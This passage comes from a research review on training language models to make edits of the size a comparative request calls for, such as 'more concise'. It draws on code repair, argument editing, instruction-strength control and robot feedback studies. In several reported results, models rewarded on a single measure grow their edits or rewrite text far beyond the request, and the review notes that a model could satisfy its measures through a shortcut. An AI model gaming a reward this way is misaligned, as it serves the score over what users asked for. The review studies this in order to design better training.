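Fine-tuning on the known repairs fixed almost all of the programs with familiar bug types but fewer than half of those with new ones. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular bugs rather than to make small repairs in general. Its excess was tiny, but that was measured only on the repairs that worked. The model also lost much of its general coding ability, on which it had scored 32.6% before training. Reinforcement learning fixed 78.2% of the programs with new bug types, about as many as preference training, with roughly half the excess and no loss of general ability.

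The benefit over no training is clearest in a repeat of the experiment with one bug per program. Reinforcement learning left the success rate on new bug types almost unchanged (74.5% before and 75.3% after) but cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024. The preference for small edits also carried over to real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training programs. The excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 on those bugs, though the model could fix only about 7% of them both before and after training.

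Training a small set of added weights, with the original model frozen, worked nearly as well as training the whole model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill. If the same is true of comparative requests, a model may already be able to write the 180-word email and mainly need training in when to choose it.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for working repairs, and its edits grew during training until it was making more than six line changes for every ten lines of the original program. They then added a penalty for excess change, based on how large a working repair is compared with the model's other working repairs of the same program. The penalty applies only when enough of the model's attempts at that program succeed. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python and on Verilog,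 a language for designing computer chips. "Minimal" means that the repair works and changes no more than the known repair does.

| Training | Python, works | Python, minimal | Verilog, works | Verilog, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for working repairs | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with a charge for larger edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

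Asking the untrained model for minimal changes gave 66.5% on Python and 38.0% on Verilog. The gains from training weren't always this large. A smaller model rose only from 34.1% to 37.4% on Verilog.

Two features of this method would suit prose. The reward doesn't use the known repair, which helps because no one knows the smallest correct edit to the tenant's email. The method also delays the penalty, which matters because an untouched email contains no unrequested changes, so a penalty applied too early could teach a model to leave drafts alone. But the penalty would need to cover only the changes that the request gave no reason to make, because a bug fix that works can hardly be too small, while "make it more concise" calls for a change of a certain size.

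### Training edits to people's arguments

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth did train a model to edit prose, in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. Their aim was to make online arguments more appropriate, for example by removing insults or clearing up confusing claims. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests a set of edits, each of which replaces one stretch of text within a sentence. Three checks compare each edited sentence with the original:

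- Similarity. A program that represents meanings as lists of numbers has to find the two sentences about as close as 99% of human edits are.
- Fluency. The classifier described earlier has to find that the edit doesn't make the sentence less fluent.
- Conformity. The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words has to look like a human edit. A small language model trained on such patterns rejects unusual ones, such as an edit that spans a long passage but changes a single word.

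The fluency check lets a writer accept or reject each suggestion separately. Suppose a model changes "the pipes leak" to "the pipe leaks" as two suggestions, one for each word. A writer who accepted only one would get a grammatical error, so both suggestions would fail the check. To pass, the model has to combine the changes into one suggestion.

The reward adds a score for the whole argument:

reward = w × appropriateness of the revised argument + (1 − w) × share of suggestions that pass all three checks

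The weight w sets the balance. To score appropriateness, the researchers apply only the suggestions that pass and give the result to another classifier, which doesn't see the original. This part of the reward therefore measures how appropriate the argument is, not how much it has improved. In effect, the model learns to make the argument appropriate, and the original affects the reward only through the three checks.

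The table shows results for 225 inappropriate arguments. GPT-5 received the same instructions but no special training.

| Model | Suggestions that pass all checks | Similarity to the original argument | Arguments judged appropriate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 54.3% | 0.71 | 40.4% |
| Llama, reward for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 0.33 | 89.8% |
| Llama, full reward | 66.9% | 0.74 | 42.2% |
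| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 0.63 | 61.8% |

The second row is a real counterpart to "Boiler!". With appropriateness as the only reward, the model made nine in ten arguments appropriate but kept little of the original text. The full reward prevented this loss, but it also removed nearly all the gain in appropriateness over the untrained model. The rise in passing suggestions is also less impressive than it looks, because the checks that measured it were part of the reward.

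Running the trained model on its own output for 11 rounds raised the share of appropriate arguments by 24 percentage points. Similarity to the original fell by 0.24, even though each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed.

People saw little difference between the trained and untrained models' individual edits. Three English speakers rated 200 suggestions on a five-point scale and gave the trained model 4.46 for human-likeness and the untrained one 4.42. Only the gain in fluency, from 4.38 to 4.46, was statistically significant. But when they compared whole arguments for overall quality, they ranked the eleventh-round version best in 82% of cases and the first-round version best in 9%.

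The judges therefore accepted considerable drift from the author's words, though they didn't simply reward large changes. An older system's rewrites were even less similar to the originals on the same measure, and the judges ranked those last in 72% of cases. But the judges hadn't written the arguments, and they were asked about overall quality, so they had little reason to object to a change of meaning. A developer who used such judgements to train a model on comparative requests could teach it to change more than users wanted, so the judgements should come from the people who made the requests.

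### Training a model to follow an instruction more or less strongly

*DIAL* (2026) opens with the question of how short an answer should be when a user types "Keep it short". In its illustration, the model's reply is so brief that the user objects. The paper proposes letting the user set a level, α, for how strongly the model follows an instruction. At α = 1 the instruction has its normal influence, and at α = 2 it has about twice as much. The calculation is the same as for the slider in *From Words to Widgets* and requires running the model twice for every token, once with the instruction and once without. For *DIAL*, the researchers trained a small add-on that imitates the result in a single run.

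During training, the add-on receives an instruction and a random level between 0.5 and 2. The model writes an answer with the add-on's help, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the two runs would give. Nobody has to write example answers or judge the results. Training on about 15,000 short descriptions of concepts, such as a Shakespearean style, took about four hours on one graphics processor, and the finished system generated text at 96% to 99% of the original model's speed.

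On Google's Gemma 2 9B, model judges rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly answers expressed concepts absent from the training set. The score rose smoothly from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2, compared with 1.29 for an ordinary prompt. Writing the level in the prompt as a number gave less precise control. But the add-on is less reliable for instructions about the whole answer, such as its length or format, which is the kind the paper opens with. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B got worse at following these when the researchers combined the add-on with an ordinary prompt at α = 2.

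A graded level would give "slightly", "more" and "much more" different settings, but the developer would still have to find out which level matches which word. The answer probably differs by property, since *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) found that one fixed set of degree words controlled intensity much less accurately than words chosen for each property and model. The baseline also remains a problem, as it was for the slider. If the tenant's request is "rewrite this email, more concisely", removing "more concisely" leaves "rewrite this email", so even level 0 may differ from her draft.

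*Kontinuous Kontext* (Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image editing, avoided the second obstacle by starting from the user's own picture. Each training example has a source image, an instruction, a strength from 0 to 1 and the matching result. An existing model made the full edit, and another program blended it with the source to produce five steps in between. The researchers then discarded sequences with uneven steps or other faults, which reduced 110,000 examples to 64,000. At strength 0 the image is essentially unchanged, as a comparative reading requires. But strength 1 is the existing model's full edit, so if that model overshoots, the top of the scale will be too strong.

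### Learning from "faster" and "closer"

Robotics researchers have trained systems on comparatives. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot arm carry out a task and then comments, for example, "move farther from the stove". The baseline is always clear because it is the movement the person has just seen.

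The training examples are sets of three: a movement A, a movement B, and a comment that describes how B differs from A. The system turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and each comment into an arrow, v. Training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(v · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the arrow for "move faster" points the same way as the step from A to B, much as Winn and Muresan's arrow for "lighter" points from one colour to another. On new movements and comments in two simulated settings, the arrow pointed in broadly the right direction in 84.9% and 82.9% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

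The system also learns what a person wants from the comment they choose. Someone who says "move farther from the stove" presumably prefers a movement that stays farther from it to the one they saw. They could have said "move faster" instead, so distance from the stove probably matters more to them than speed. Yang and colleagues trained on both inferences, and the combination worked better than either alone. Similarly, a tenant who types "more concise" when she could have typed "more polite" gives some evidence of which problem bothers her more.

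Ten people then taught a real robot to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They rated this method 23.9% higher on average than one in which they chose between two movements, and took 11.3% less time per response even though they had to type. However, eight of them found choosing convenient, compared with six for typing.

The method handles direction better than amount. Training pushed all the arrows towards the same length, so "a little faster" and "much faster" would probably produce similar steps. When the system improved a movement using only the latest comment, it kept no record of earlier comments, so it could get stuck switching between good movements without reaching the best one. A writing model that is given only the latest draft could get stuck in the same way.

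*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for the amount of change instead of training. The robot helps people with tasks such as scratching an itch, and a language model interprets their spoken requests. "Go slower" halves the planned speed, because people in early trials could notice a change of that size. The model chooses other amounts for "slightly" and "much", up to a factor of three. It receives the last exchange, so it can interpret "a little bit more", and it asks a question when a request is unclear. Eighteen older adults used the system successfully. These rules cover the baseline, the amount and when to ask, but a factor of two would be a poor default for the tenant's email, since it would cut 240 words to 120.

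### The data that are missing

Only the two robot systems respond directly to comparative requests, and only one of them learned to do so by training. The other results come from related tasks and are useful here only if they carry over.

| Work | Request | Starting point | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (robot arm) | "move faster" | the movement just shown | nothing specific |
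| Ziegenbein and colleagues | make an argument appropriate | the original argument, in the checks only | a push towards full appropriateness |
| Zhu and colleagues | fix a bug | the faulty program | the known repair |
| Zhang and colleagues (*LARFT*) | write a stated number of words | none | the number |
| *DIAL* | follow an instruction at a given level | the answer without the instruction | the level |
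| Parihar and colleagues | edit an image at a given strength | the source image | the strength |

None of this work supplies examples that combine a person's own draft, their comparative request and the result they would use. A fairly easy way to collect such examples is to let people accept or reject each edit separately. Suppose a model suggests eight independent cuts to the tenant's email that remove 90 words in total. Applying them one at a time, starting with the cut that loses least, gives nine versions, from 240 words down to 150. She picks the version she would send and restores anything she misses. Her choice shows how much she wanted to cut, and what she restores shows which cuts went too far.

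The collection would also need to vary draft length and degree words, as in the tests. It should include cases where the right response is to change little or nothing, such as an email with nothing left to cut or a summary with no bias to remove. Without them, training would teach a model to make a visible change in response to every request.

The developer should keep some properties out of training. A model trained on "shorter" and "more formal" may learn only those two edits, just as the fine-tuned model learned to reverse particular bugs, and testing it on "warmer" would reveal this. The developer should also leave at least one of the six measures from the previous section out of the reward. The return error is a good candidate, because a model that had learned to satisfy the other five through a shortcut would not have practiced getting back to where it started.
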